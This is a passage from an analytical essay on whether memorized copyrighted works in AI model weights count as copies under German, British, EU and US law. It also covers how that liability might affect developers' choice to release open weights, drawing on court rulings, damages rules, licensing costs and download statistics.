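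The court prohibited Suno from training on the songs, storing them in its models, offering those models to the public and producing the outputs. It also ordered Suno to disclose the scale of its use and held it liable for damages, in an amount yet to be set. The prohibition on training is unusual because the training took place in the United States. The court heard that claim under a special rule that lets German collecting societies bring all their claims against one infringer in the same court. It then applied American law to the training and rejected fair use on all four factors. It did not decide whether the weights would count as a copy under American law.

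The two judgments carry less weight than independent rulings would because the same chamber of one regional court decided both. Both cases involved closed models, so the court had no reason to consider what happens when a developer publishes its weights. But the court found infringement in Suno's case because the songs were in weights stored on servers in Germany. The same reasoning would seem to apply to anyone in Germany who downloads an open-weight model that has memorized a song, including a research group.

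### *Getty Images v. Stability AI*

In the English case, Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI over Stable Diffusion, a model that anyone could download. Getty dropped its claim about training during the trial because it had no evidence that the training had taken place in the United Kingdom. Its main remaining copyright claim was that Stability had imported an "infringing copy" by making the model available in the country. Under British law, an imported article can be an infringing copy if making it in the United Kingdom would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that the model met this test because training it in Britain would have involved copying Getty's photographs.

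Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted part of the argument, holding that an "article" need not be a physical object, so a file of weights could qualify. But she also held that an article is an infringing copy only if it contained the work at some point. Stable Diffusion's weights changed as the program processed Getty's photographs, but on the evidence before her, they had never stored any of the photographs. Lemley and Cooper quote the judgment's statement that a single training image has only a limited effect on the weights.

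The Getty ruling conflicts with the Munich judgments less than the opposite outcomes suggest. GEMA presented outputs that matched its songs and argued that the songs were in the model. Getty argued that the copying during training was enough, which the judge rejected. It did not argue that its photographs were in the weights. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues extracted training images from Stable Diffusion in a 2023 study, so the model had memorized some pictures. A British claimant who could show that its photographs were among them would have an argument that Getty did not make.

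The judgment protects developers of open-weight models from claims based only on training abroad. But the judge's view that an intangible file can be an infringing copy would help a claimant who could prove memorization. In December 2025 she gave Getty permission to appeal.

### The case before the Court of Justice

The Munich court interpreted EU directives, so the Court of Justice of the European Union could overrule its reasoning. The EU court's first case on generative AI, *Like Company v. Google*, comes from Hungary. Like Company, which runs news websites, alleges that Google used its articles to train Gemini and that the Gemini chatbot reproduced them in answers to users between June 2023 and May 2024.

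In an opinion delivered on November 3, 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar advised the Court of Justice of the European Union not to answer the two questions about training. According to the Court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he found no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on the articles. He also considered that training is not an "online use" of a press publication, which is what the publishers' special right covers. He nevertheless considered that the text and data mining exception generally permits training on protected works. One of the limits is that access must be lawful, so developers may not collect works from obviously illegal sources such as pirate sites, as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EuGH-Gutachten*.

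Szpunar (2026) discusses the trained model under its own heading in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, in the part on whether training involves reproduction. The Court's press release does not cover his answer. He regards the questions in that part as hypothetical, and he warns that some of his views on them are provisional and that he may refine them in later cases. The opinion does not bind the Court, although the judges often follow such advice. They began deliberating in November 2026. If they follow Szpunar, they will decide the case on the chatbot's use of articles it retrieves from the web when a user asks a question, and the Munich court's view of weights will remain untested at the European level.

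Szpunar thinks the exception normally covers training, which is still hard to reconcile with the broadest part of the Suno judgment. There, the Munich court would exclude training on protected works if developers cannot prevent memorization. Szpunar's view could be compatible with the court's narrower holding that the exception does not cover copies left in the weights. A developer would then be free to train a model but still be liable for what the model had memorized.

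The *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* in *Like Company* warns that a rash decision could push Europe towards a licensing economy in which multinational companies, mostly from outside Europe, offer AI as a service. Open-weight developers would have the same reason to fear a broad version of the Munich rule.

### Is statistical encoding a copy?

The disagreement over the Munich judgments is partly about what counts as storage. Wyczik objects in *Lost in (incidental) memorization* that the court found an infringement in the OpenAI case merely because someone could reconstruct the lyrics from the model's parameters, even though the model contained no physical copy. Wyczik argues that this stretches reproduction far beyond its intended scope and undermines the text and data mining exceptions. Okoń asks in *Memorization of Copyrighted Works by AI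 Models Under EU Law* whether a probabilistic encoding that nobody can perceive should count as reproduction.

The wording of EU law supports the court's view, because the reproduction right covers copies made "by any means and in any form", in whole or in part. The court compared a model to a progressively stored JPEG, which scatters a picture's information through the file, and to an MP3, which discards sounds that people cannot hear. Suno argued that a copy must have a stable location from which it can be reliably retrieved. The court replied that the law does not require this and that, with full access to the weights, the condition was met anyway. People who download an open-weight model have that access.

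A second objection is that extracting a text from a model does not necessarily show that the model contains a copy. Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2026) argue this in *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright*, comparing extraction to experiments in which scientists reconstruct a picture from a scan of someone's brain. The scan carries information about the picture, but a separate program has to build a recognisable image from it. Lemley and Cooper reply that extraction involves no second program, because the model produces the text itself. Properly designed tests also check that the words did not come from the prompt. The reply is convincing for long passages of prose, which a short prompt cannot supply.

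A better argument for the critics is that copyright should not cover copies that no person ever reads. Oren Bracha, a legal scholar cited by Haviv and colleagues, argues that purely physical copying falls outside the expressive domain that copyright protects. Other scholars would exempt machine learning as a non-expressive use. Lemley and Cooper are somewhat sympathetic to this as policy but doubt that it is current American law. American courts protect unpublished letters and have generally refused to require that a copy communicate anything to anyone. The argument would also be weaker for a novel memorized in open weights than for one in a closed system, since anyone who downloads the weights can try to read the novel.

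### Does the prompt or the training cause the copy?

OpenAI and Suno blamed the person who wrote the prompts. This defence combines the factual question of where the protected expression came from with the legal question of who is responsible for the copy.

The Munich court's factual reasoning about Suno has a gap. The court correctly said that repeating an identical prompt does not steer a model, because the input and the probabilities stay the same. But repetition gives the claimant more outputs to choose from, so a chance resemblance is more likely in 176 attempts than in one. A control like those in the book studies would give Suno the lyrics of songs it had never processed and measure how often it produced their melodies by chance. The court relied instead on the length and complexity of the matches, and it refused to appoint an expert because Suno had offered no alternative explanation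 for them. Its conclusion may well be right, especially for the song that needed only four attempts, but the 176 attempts are an obvious point to challenge on appeal.

The number of attempts would also matter under Lemley and Cooper's test. A song that appears once in four tries is easy to extract, while one that appears once in 176 is much closer to the cases in which they think the copy comes into existence only when the model generates it. The Munich court considered the number of attempts only in rejecting GEMA's claim that Suno made the songs available on demand, reasoning that users could not get them at a time of their choosing. It then held that offering the models infringed a broader right of communication to the public, which does not depend on whether anyone retrieves the songs.

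The court held Suno responsible because Suno had chosen the training data, designed the models and caused them to memorize the songs. An American developer might answer that nobody decided to make these particular copies, and Lemley and Cooper think a court might accept that copies left behind by training were not made deliberately. In Germany, the result may differ when users obtain an output only through prompts that push the model towards a particular song. Conventus Law's account suggests that a court would then have to consider whether the developer was only an intermediary.

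The argument that the user is responsible is much weaker for a copy in the weights than for one in an output, because any song in the weights was there before anyone typed a prompt. A developer who publishes weights and leaves others to run them could therefore have a stronger defence than Suno against claims over outputs, but still be liable for the copy in the weights.

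## Why might liability weigh more on released weights than on hosted models?

If a court holds that a model contains copies of certain novels, a developer that hosts the model has those copies on its own servers, while one that releases the weights has also given them to everyone who downloaded the file and cannot get them back. In the United States, this weakens the developer's defences and limits what a court order can achieve, but it does not raise the standard damages, which depend on the number of works, not downloads. Hosting carries a different risk, because the host runs the model that produces the outputs.

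### What a release adds

US copyright law gives owners control over both making copies and distributing them to the public. Lemley and Cooper point out that a closed developer surely keeps many copies of its model in-house, each of which might infringe, but doesn't distribute them widely. A developer of open-weight models presumably makes a new copy of every memorized work each time it supplies the model file.

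Cooper and colleagues report that people downloaded Llama 3.1 70B from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, 105,029 times in May 2025 alone, ten months after its release. They take one million as a conservative estimate of total downloads and say that a court could count each one as an infringing distribution of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The court could count another million for every other copyrighted book of which the model had memorized more than a trivial amount.

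A release also makes fair use harder to argue. Courts are more lenient towards intermediate copies, which a company uses only inside a larger process, than towards copies that reach outsiders. A hosted model that contains a novel but produces only new text is arguably an intermediate copy. When a company sells or releases the weights, the model itself is the product. Cooper and colleagues think the rulings that excuse training apply less well to that situation, though they don't think this rules out fair use.

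They draw a similar contrast with Google Books. In 2015 the Second Circuit allowed Google to scan books and show short snippets, and it rejected the plaintiffs' argument that hackers might break into the internal database and take the full text. Extracting *Harry Potter* from downloaded weights requires no such break-in.

A host's filters may also help it in court by supporting the argument that a copy nobody can practically retrieve is too trivial to count. Lemley and Cooper compare such a copy to a picture that appears briefly in the background of a film, which courts sometimes excuse even when the whole picture is in the shot. A developer of open weights could still argue that a passage is hard to extract from the model itself, but it could not rely on a filter that users can delete.

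If a host loses in court, it can take the model offline and replace it. Released weights stay in circulation whatever the court decides, so a judge might be more willing to block a release in advance.

### Evidence and borders

Anyone can test released weights for memorization, so releasing them gives copyright holders a way to gather evidence against the developer. Cooper and colleagues ran more than 3,000 experiments in 394 days of GPU time (GPUs are the processors that run most AI models), or about three hours per experiment. A novelist could have her book tested for very little money. With a closed model, she can only send prompts to the service, and to learn more she usually has to sue and ask the court to order disclosure. Stober and Dornis (2025), in *Generative AI Training and Copyright Law*, complain that the limited availability of models considerably slows research on memorization.

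Developers can run the same tests before a release, but they have far more works to check. Lemley and Cooper don't think it is feasible to find everything a model has memorized. At the average rate in the 200-book study, testing all of Books3 on one model would take roughly 28,000 GPU days, or a month on 1,000 GPUs. A company the size of Meta could probably afford that, but Books3 is only a small part of what Meta used to train Llama, and smaller developers have far fewer resources.

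This advantage for authors is easy to overstate. GEMA won both of its Munich cases over closed models using only the models' outputs. Stability AI, which had released its weights, won against Getty in London, although Getty never argued that the weights contained its photographs.

A host can also choose where to keep its servers. Suno could avoid further liability for storing the songs in Germany by moving its servers elsewhere. But The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the Munich court treated offering the model to the public as a separate infringement. Suno would therefore have to block German users as well. A developer that releases weights has less control over where copies are kept. Each download in Germany puts a copy on a German computer, and if the developer blocks German users, they can get the file from somebody else.

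### Where hosting is the greater risk

Keeping the weights private does not remove the novels from them, so under the copy theory a host infringes too.

The host may also have to answer for every infringing output. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, a million users each happen to enter the opening of a memorized passage, and the model completes it once in 1,000 tries, so the host produces about 1,000 copies. With released weights, users run the model themselves, and the developer's link to what they produce is less direct. The researchers think the case against a developer is strong when simple prompts bring out the text, and weaker when a user, who may be a plaintiff's lawyer, runs hundreds or thousands of prompts to get one infringing reply.

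If courts cared only about outputs, releasing weights could be the safer choice. TechnoLlama's *Persistence of memorization*, a blog post on the London and Munich rulings, argues for roughly this approach of judging models by their outputs. It rejects the claim that anyone who releases a model is distributing the works used to train it, because memorization is rare and good training practices can reduce it. "The proof is in the output", it says. This is a reasonable objection to treating every model as a store of all its training data, but it is less persuasive for *Harry Potter* in Llama 3.1 70B, where the output is nearly the whole book.

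### What an American court can order

The Copyright Act, in the official text on GovInfo, gives a court several powers:

- It can issue an injunction, on terms it considers reasonable, to prevent or restrain infringement. The order applies throughout the United States.
- It can impound allegedly infringing copies while the case is pending, along with equipment for reproducing them.
- In its final judgment, it can order the "destruction or other reasonable disposition" of the infringing copies.
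- It can award the copyright owner either actual damages plus the infringer's profits, or statutory damages, which are a fixed range per work. The owner may choose between them at any time before final judgment.

Congress added the words "other reasonable disposition" in 1976 so that judges could avoid needless waste, for example by having infringing goods sold or given to the plaintiff. A judge could perhaps use the same flexibility to leave a model in service on condition that the developer filters its outputs. This condition would be practical for a hosted model but almost impossible to supervise for released weights stored on thousands of private computers.

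The rule for recovering an infringer's profits is harder on companies that host models than on those that release weights. The copyright owner has to prove only the infringer's gross revenue, and the infringer must then prove its expenses and how much of the revenue came from something other than the copyrighted work. A company with millions of paying users has much more revenue to account for than one that gives its weights away. Still, a single novel contributes very little to a general chatbot's income, and a developer should usually be able to show this.

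A copyright owner can claim statutory damages without proving any loss, but generally only for works registered with the Copyright Office before the infringement began. The court can award between $750 and $30,000 for each work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. According to the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, infringement may be wilful if the infringer knew about it or recklessly disregarded the possibility. A developer that keeps offering a model after researchers have extracted an entire novel from it would be in a weak position to deny wilfulness.

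The table applies these amounts to a model that contains copies of 100 registered novels, and to one that contains 10,000.

| Novels in the weights | At $750 each | At $30,000 each | At $150,000 each (wilful) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $75,000 | $3 million | $15 million |
| 10,000 | $7.5 million | $300 million | $1.5 billion |

Statutory damages do not increase with the number of downloads. According to the House of Representatives committee's notes on GovInfo, one infringer of one work owes a single award "no matter how many acts of infringement are involved". The range for 100 novels is therefore $75,000 to $3 million, or up to $15 million if the developer infringed wilfully, whether people download the model once or a million times. The award for each work covers every infringement of it in the lawsuit, including copies made for training, the copy in the weights and copies in outputs.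 A developer that hosts its model and one that releases the weights would thus face the same range of statutory damages for the same novels.

The number of downloads may matter more for actual damages than for statutory damages. If an author could show that downloads replaced sales, or that a publisher would have charged a licence fee for each copy, the loss would grow with the number of downloads. Cooper and colleagues note that actual damages can far exceed the statutory maximum, but they think people are unlikely to use a model to read a book when there are easier ways to pirate one. A million downloads of Llama therefore represent far fewer than a million lost sales of *Harry Potter*. A judge could also consider the number of downloads when choosing an amount within the statutory range, but this would have a smaller effect.

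The number of works makes the biggest difference. In July 2026, a federal judge gave final approval to a $1.5 billion settlement between Anthropic and a group of authors and publishers (Morales, 2026, *Anthropic hit with largest-ever $1.5 billion penalty in copyright lawsuit*). The settlement concerned a pirated library of about seven million books, not the contents of a model. At the wilful rate, a developer would face the same sum if its model contained 10,000 registered novels, or about 5% of the titles in Books3. The 5% figure is illustrative, because the 200-book study was too small to show what share of Books3 any model has memorized.

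The total can also vary greatly depending on what counts as one work. A company that photographs cars has sued Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt, alleging that they trained on at least 100,000 of its pictures, according to Law360's *Stability And Runway Trained AI On 100K Car Pics, Suit Says*. If each photograph were a separate registered work, the statutory minimum would be $75 million. But the statute treats all the parts of a compilation as one work, so a court that saw the pictures as parts of a catalogue would make far fewer awards. Under the copy theory, the company would also have to prove that the model had memorized each picture.

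### How serious is the threat?

Cooper and colleagues describe the combined risk of damages and destruction orders as "an existential threat to the companies training these models" if open-weight models contain a particularly large number of memorized books. They could not determine from their study whether this is the case, though they found little memorization of most books. A $15 million award would have little effect on Meta, but it could easily bankrupt a small company or end a university project.

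Cooper and colleagues also give a reason to expect fewer large awards. In a class action, a few plaintiffs sue on behalf of many people whose claims raise the same questions. Memorization varies so much from book to book that Cooper and colleagues doubt a court could decide everyone's claim together. Without class actions, most authors would have to bring their own cases, and many would find that too expensive. But the statute lets courts order the losing side to pay the winner's legal fees, which makes a strong claim over a single book more worth bringing.

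An order to destroy a model could be worse for its developer than damages. Nobody can reliably remove one novel from finished weights, so a developer that lost in court might have to train a new model. Stanford Law School's summary of The Atlantic's *AI's Memorization Crisis* (2026) raises the possibility that courts would force companies to retrain from scratch on properly licensed material. A host could lose the model its business depends on. If the developer had already released the weights, the order would hurt its business less but leave most of the copies untouched.

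Plaintiffs in numerous cases have asked courts to order the destruction of models. The New York Times, for instance, wants every GPT model that incorporates its articles destroyed. No court appears to have ordered a developer to destroy a model over copyright, and Lemley and Cooper think there are good equitable reasons not to. The Suno judgment comes closest, because its ban on offering models that contain the songs could amount to withdrawal in Germany if Suno cannot remove the songs. But the judgment isn't final, and it concerns a hosted service, which Suno can switch off.

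Cooper and colleagues see "no good policy reason" for copyright law to treat open-weight models more harshly than closed ones. They suggest that lawmakers may want to stop courts from declaring models unlawful copies, so that developers don't face crushing liability for models that mostly produce new text. But they do not recommend protecting every open-weight model. For example, they think a developer that deliberately repeated certain books in its training data would deserve less sympathy. Lemley and Cooper likewise see no good policy reason for the harsher treatment of open weights, which they describe as the result of applying the law strictly. Lemley, who co-wrote both papers, has represented Meta and Stability AI, which both release weights.

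An author could reply that the difference makes sense because a release puts the copy permanently beyond anyone's control, with no filter between the reader and the book. This is a serious point for a novel that a model reproduces almost in full, but it is much weaker for scattered passages that somebody could recover only with the original book in hand. Such passages are more typical of what the book studies found.

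### Who else could be liable?

People who download released weights could be sued as well as the developer, because a copy in the weights travels with the file and, under American law, people can infringe copyright without knowing it. The House committee's notes say that courts should make separate awards against people who infringe the same work independently of one another. Patry (2007), in *several liability and statutory damages*, describes this as an exception to the general rule of one award per work. A million downloads could therefore create a very large number of separate infringers, although they don't give an author a million awards against the developer.

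A site such as Hugging Face stores released weights and sends a copy to each person who downloads them. Section 512 of the Copyright Act protects a site from damages over material its users upload only if the site did not know about the infringement, did not profit directly from infringement it could control, and promptly removes the material when a copyright owner sends a valid notice. The uploader can object, and the site may then restore the material unless the owner sues.

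Under this notice-and-takedown system, a site could remove a model before any court had considered whether the model was a copy. The site cannot remove one novel from the weights and leave the rest available, so a complaint about a single book would affect everyone who uses the model. The site's protection from liability would not cover models that its own staff publish.

A business that downloads an open-weight model and sells access to it has made its own copy, and it also produces the outputs. It is in much the same position as a closed developer, except that it had no say in the training data, though it can at least add filters.

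Someone who fine-tunes an open-weight model usually starts by copying all its weights, and the finished model may still contain most of the memorized text. Liu and colleagues found that further training can also make hidden text easier to extract. A fine-tuner who publishes the complete new model is distributing copies, just as the original developer did, but one who publishes only a small file of changes for others to combine with the original weights probably isn't distributing the memorized text.

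A research group that downloads the weights makes a copy but usually doesn't distribute it. Its fair use argument should be stronger than the developer's. Stober and Dornis similarly think that, for training, a research institution doing non-commercial science might have a better claim than a company building a competing product. If the defence failed, the laboratory would face the same range of statutory damages per work as anyone else. A court can reduce the minimum from $750 to $200 per work for an infringer that had no reason to suspect infringement. For 100 novels, that lowers the minimum from $75,000 to $20,000. A group that studies memorization would find it hard to claim ignorance. American law offers universities some further relief from damages.

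Under British law, a business that imports, possesses or distributes an infringing copy made by somebody else is liable for doing so only if it knew, or had reason to believe, that the copy was infringing. Getty relied on provisions of this kind against Stability AI. A hosting site or laboratory might therefore avoid this liability until an author sent it convincing evidence that a particular model contained her book. But the knowledge requirement does not apply to copying, and downloading a file makes a copy. If a British court found that a model's weights contained a novel, a laboratory that had downloaded them could be liable for that copy even if it had never heard of the book.

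Most authors would have little reason to sue a laboratory, since the model's developer has more money and has done more to spread their books. The laboratory is more likely to suffer indirectly, when a hosting site removes a model after a complaint or a university's lawyers advise against downloading it.

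## Would developers respond by keeping their weights private?

Some might, but there is little sign of it so far. Developers have often withheld training data because of copyright, but they have rarely cited copyright as a reason for withholding weights. Several companies published very large open-weight models in 2026, after the first Munich judgment. Those releases are weak evidence of what developers would do after a final ruling against them, because OpenAI has appealed that judgment and no American court has decided whether weights are copies.

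### The available responses

A developer that fears a copyright claim over its weights can keep them private. It can also buy licences for the works, train only on permitted data (public-domain, openly licensed or specifically licensed material), reduce memorization before release, keep the model out of certain countries, or publish the weights anyway and accept the risk. The table gives a rough estimate of how each response would affect different developers.

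| Response | Large company | Start-up | University or non-profit | Laboratory abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close the model | Easy if it already sells access | Costly if customers come for open weights | Defeats the purpose of most projects | Depends on whether it sells access |
| Buy licences | Affordable for many works | Affordable in a narrow field | Mostly out of reach | Affordable for some, with less pressure to pay |
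| Train on permitted data | Affordable, but the model is weaker | Suits small or specialised models | The most practical option | Affordable, with less reason to do it |
| Reduce memorization | Affordable | Basic steps affordable | Basic steps affordable | Affordable |
| Exclude some countries | Loses customers | Loses customers | Conflicts with open science | Easy if it has few customers there |
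| Accept the risk | Affordable unless the model has memorized thousands of works | One lawsuit could end the company | One lawsuit could end the project | Affordable if its assets are out of reach |

Keeping the weights private only partly protects a developer, because a developer that hosts its own model can still be liable. A university that trained a model for others to study would defeat that purpose by keeping the weights private.

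Almost any developer can afford to remove duplicates from its training data, but some risk remains.

Meta has already denied a licence to developers based in the European Union, though over regulation rather than copyright. The exclusion applied to the Llama 3.2 models that process images, released in 2024. A clause like this can't keep the weights out of Europe, but it may help the company that released them in court.

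Large companies can most easily afford the risk. The American maximum of $15 million in statutory damages for 100 novels is about 0.1% of the $14.3 billion that Meta spent in 2025 on a 49% stake in the data company Scale AI, according to Fortune (2026).

### Withheld data and withheld weights

The clearest effect of copyright has been on datasets. In 2020 the non-profit research group EleutherAI published the Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection of text for training language models. It included Books3, the pirated books that Cooper and colleagues later used to measure memorization. In August 2023 the Danish anti-piracy group Rights Alliance got the site that hosted Books3 to take it down. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) reports that takedown notices under American copyright law also targeted the Pile itself.

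The weights of models trained on the same books stayed online, and Cooper and colleagues could still test one of them, EleutherAI's own Pythia 12B, in 2025. A folder of complete novels was an obvious target for copyright owners, but few of them would have known that a file of weights might contain a novel too. Once a court has ruled that weights can be copies, copyright owners may behave differently from how they did in 2023.

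EleutherAI's 2025 blog post *The Common Pile v0.1* gives the most direct evidence of a chilling effect. Researchers at some companies told EleutherAI that they could not release their work on training data because of lawsuits. EleutherAI adds that dozens of lawsuits had barely changed where companies got their data but had drastically reduced what they disclosed about it. *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (Baack, Biderman and colleagues, 2025) likewise says that both companies and public-interest developers commonly cite the threat of litigation as a reason for disclosing less.

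This testimony has limits. EleutherAI doesn't name the researchers or say how many there were, and it campaigns for open data. It dates the decline in disclosure to 2023, when competition between AI companies also became much more intense, so some companies may have kept quiet to protect trade secrets. But the researchers themselves blamed lawsuits, and that explanation makes sense. Publishing a dataset distributes complete copies of the works in it and lets every author check for theirs. A company loses very little by keeping it private, because customers don't need the dataset to use the model.

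EleutherAI also observes that the number of public training datasets has grown much more slowly than the number of public models. This gap would be harder to explain if copyright discouraged both kinds of release equally. *The German Commons* (2025), a paper on openly licensed German text, describes the same pattern, with developers releasing their weights under open licences while the licensing of the training data remains unclear.

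At least one developer has given copyright as a reason for withholding weights. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) describes two versions of a research model, one fine-tuned on a full set of 2,657 articles and the other only on those with permissive licences. The developer released the permissive version but kept the full-data version private because it could find no settled law on whether those weights could carry an open licence. Both versions started from Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen3-4B-Base, so the precaution covered only the fine-tuning data, not text that the base model had already memorized.

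*Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a paper on a Tamil language model from another small developer, takes a bolder view of the same uncertainty. It discusses a training dataset with a non-commercial licence and argues that a model is not a copy or adaptation of the dataset used to train it, but concedes that this is "a position, not a settled legal question". The model's developers also wrote to two companies whose terms restricted training on the output of their text-scanning systems. By late October 2026, neither had given permission.

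These examples are too few to show how common each reaction is. Counting releases wouldn't show this either, because nobody can count the models that developers decided not to publish. Small developers are probably underrepresented in the evidence, since a university would have no reason to announce that its lawyers had advised against a release.

### Other reasons for closing a model

The strongest American models were closed before copyright litigation became a serious threat. OpenAI released GPT-4 without its weights in March 2023, about three months before the first book authors sued the company. The GPT-4 technical report cited competition and safety as the reasons for withholding details of the model's size, training and data. A company in legal danger has good reason not to list lawsuits among its motives, so such statements don't rule out copyright as a motive, but selling access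 to a model is a sufficient motive for keeping it private.

In August 2025, OpenAI released the weights of two GPT-OSS models under a permissive licence while the New York Times case and several authors' cases against it were still pending. Developers downloaded them heavily. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), a survey of about 1,500 leading open language models, found that the larger one, GPT-OSS 120B, far exceeded the report's download target for models its size. OpenAI kept its strongest models closed.

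Meta's policy changes are more revealing because they went in both directions. Meta released the weights of its Llama models for years, including while Richard Kadrey and other authors were suing it. It won that case on fair use in June 2025. Fortune dates Meta's turn away from openness to its reorganisation after the Scale AI deal that year. In April 2026 Meta launched the first Muse Spark model as a closed product, which Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) called a clean break from Llama.

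Meta then reversed course. On August 10 it released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a small model that runs on a personal computer, along with an essay by its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Zuckerberg warned against letting a few companies, institutions or governments control advanced AI, and wanted American open models to compete with Chinese ones, according to Chan's *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (2026). In October Meta published Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), the model received extra safety training because its weights would be public, and it met the company's thresholds for release.

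Neither of Meta's changes looks like a response to the copyright rulings. Meta moved away from open weights after winning in California, and it published its largest open model about three months after the second Munich judgment. A company that saw those judgments as a serious threat would more likely have done the opposite.

Meta still keeps a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, closed. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, cited security and performance as the reasons. Meta and OpenAI have both published a capable model while selling access to a better one. Copyright explains this poorly, since an open model that has memorized a novel creates the same legal problem however well it performs on other tasks. Revenue and fear of misuse explain it much better, because both matter more as the model improves.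 The companies may have chosen the training data for their open models more carefully, but outsiders can't check this.

Some companies make money from open models without selling access to them. Nvidia and AMD published more new model repositories in the first seven months of 2026 than anyone else, according to Wallstreetcn's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), which summarizes a Hugging Face report. Many of these models run best on the publishers' own chips, so they also promote the hardware. A chip maker has a strong reason to keep releasing models and enough money to defend them in court.

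Other regulation also affects the decision. The EU's AI Act excuses developers of genuinely open-source models from some documentation duties, and Kitson suggests that Meta's new release takes advantage of this. But the exemption is a weak explanation for releasing so large a model. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, points out that it doesn't cover models that pose systemic risk, a class that would include a leading model. The exemption also leaves the Act's copyright duties in place, so an open developer still needs a copyright policy and has to publish a summary of its training data.

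### Would open release move to other countries?

Chinese laboratories already lead in open weights. Lambert and Brand counted cumulative downloads from Hugging Face by the home country of each model's developer:

| Developer's home | Downloads by March 2025 | Downloads by March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 97 million | 1.15 billion |
| United States | 177 million | 723 million |
| Europe | 65 million | 163 million |

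Downloads are an imperfect measure of use because automated software can download the same file many times, while a company may download a model once and use it for years. Small models also dominate the totals. But Lambert and Brand found the same shift in other data. By February 2026, about 70% of new models adapted from the ones they tracked were based on Chinese models.

The lead has continued. *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), from the Chinese trade-promotion agency CCPIT, cites Hugging Face figures published in August. Alibaba's Qwen models had about 2.05 billion downloads on the site in 2026, against 418 million for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's. These totals are not comparable with those of Lambert and Brand, who tracked fewer models and filtered out some suspicious download spikes.

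Western developers increasingly build on Chinese weights too. Wallstreetcn reported that most American open models with more than 100 billion parameters released between January and July 2026 were adaptations of Chinese models. In South Korea, 49.3% of 1,845 models that local accounts published on Hugging Face between January and August had a Chinese base, up from 1.2% in 2023. The South Korean figures come from a Korean think tank and appear in Ma (2026), *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases*, an article in the Chinese state-run Global Times.

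Chinese models overtook American ones in cumulative downloads in the summer of 2025, months before any court held that a model was a copy, so copyright rulings did not cause this lead. Lambert and Brand attribute the change to DeepSeek and Alibaba releasing strong models while Meta published little. Earlier lawsuits may have made American companies more cautious, but the download figures can't show whether they did.

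A strict ruling in the United States or the EU could lead fewer American and European companies to publish weights, which would make researchers even more dependent on Chinese ones. A complete end to open release seems unlikely. A Chinese laboratory with no offices or customers in Germany has much less to fear from a Munich court than Meta does, and it can publish through ModelScope, a Chinese site, if Hugging Face removes its files.

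Authors would gain little from this outcome, because Chinese models can memorize novels too and an author would find it harder to collect damages from a company in Hangzhou than from one in California. Researchers who downloaded those models could still be liable for their own copies.

Some European developers still release their weights. Mistral, a French company with far more reason than a Chinese laboratory to worry about EU law, released Large 4, a trillion-parameter model, in 2026. Kitson describes it as a challenge to China's dominance in open weights. The release may be the best single piece of evidence that the first Munich rulings have not frightened developers into closing their models, though Mistral can reasonably hope that a higher court will overturn those rulings.

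### Do licences favour large companies?

If developers had to buy licences for everything their models might memorize, large companies could pay more easily than small ones. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors and publishers, about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books, gives some idea of the amounts involved. But it's a poor guide to what a licence should cost, because it settled claims over past piracy and gave Anthropic no right to train on the books in future.

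Actual licences have cost a similar amount per book. In November 2024, authors published by HarperCollins received an offer of $5,000 per title, split equally between author and publisher, for three years of use in AI training. At that price, 1,000 books would cost $5 million, and a collection the size of Books3, with nearly 200,000 books, almost $1 billion. Books are only a small part of a typical training set. Kandpal and colleagues cite an estimate that paying the people who wrote a model's training text, even at low wages, would cost billions of dollars.

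A licence fee of this kind is a fixed cost. If licences cost $1 billion, a company with a billion users would need to recover $1 from each, while a start-up with a million users would need $1,000 from each. The developer of an open-weight model would have more difficulty recovering the fee because many people use its model without paying. It would also need a broader licence, because permission to train on a book doesn't necessarily include permission to give everyone a file that contains it. A publisher would presumably charge more for that, or refuse.

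The European Copyright Society had this kind of concentration in mind when it warned about AI that multinationals offer as a service. The *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* adds that a licensing economy might not even settle whether creators had consented or how to share the revenue. The society's members are copyright scholars who take no funding or instructions from interested parties, which gives its warning some weight, but the warning is only a prediction about the European market.

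Authors have a strong argument that developers should pay for licences, just as they pay market prices for chips, electricity and engineers. Small laboratories can't afford those at the largest scale either, but nobody concludes that chips should be free. Because leading models are already so expensive to develop, licences would add to a barrier that mostly exists already. The fees would also go to people whose books helped to make the models useful.

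A collecting society such as GEMA can sell one licence for its whole catalogue and tie the fee to the buyer's revenue, so a university could pay very little. Such a licence would answer much of the concentration argument if it covered most of the works a developer needs and allowed the developer to publish the weights.

The argument about concentration is therefore strongest for individually negotiated licences and for developers that give their models away. It is less convincing for a start-up that sells a specialised product and may need only a few thousand works. Lawsuits could concentrate the market more than licences do. Anthropic survived a $1.5 billion settlement, but very few other developers could have.

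### Models trained on permitted data

Training on permitted data would avoid most of these problems. The best-known example of such data is the Common Pile, which EleutherAI and its partners built and published in June 2025. It contains eight terabytes of text from 30 sources, including scientific papers, government documents, old books, encyclopedias and computer code. Kandpal and colleagues used it to train two 7-billion-parameter Comma models, one on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion.

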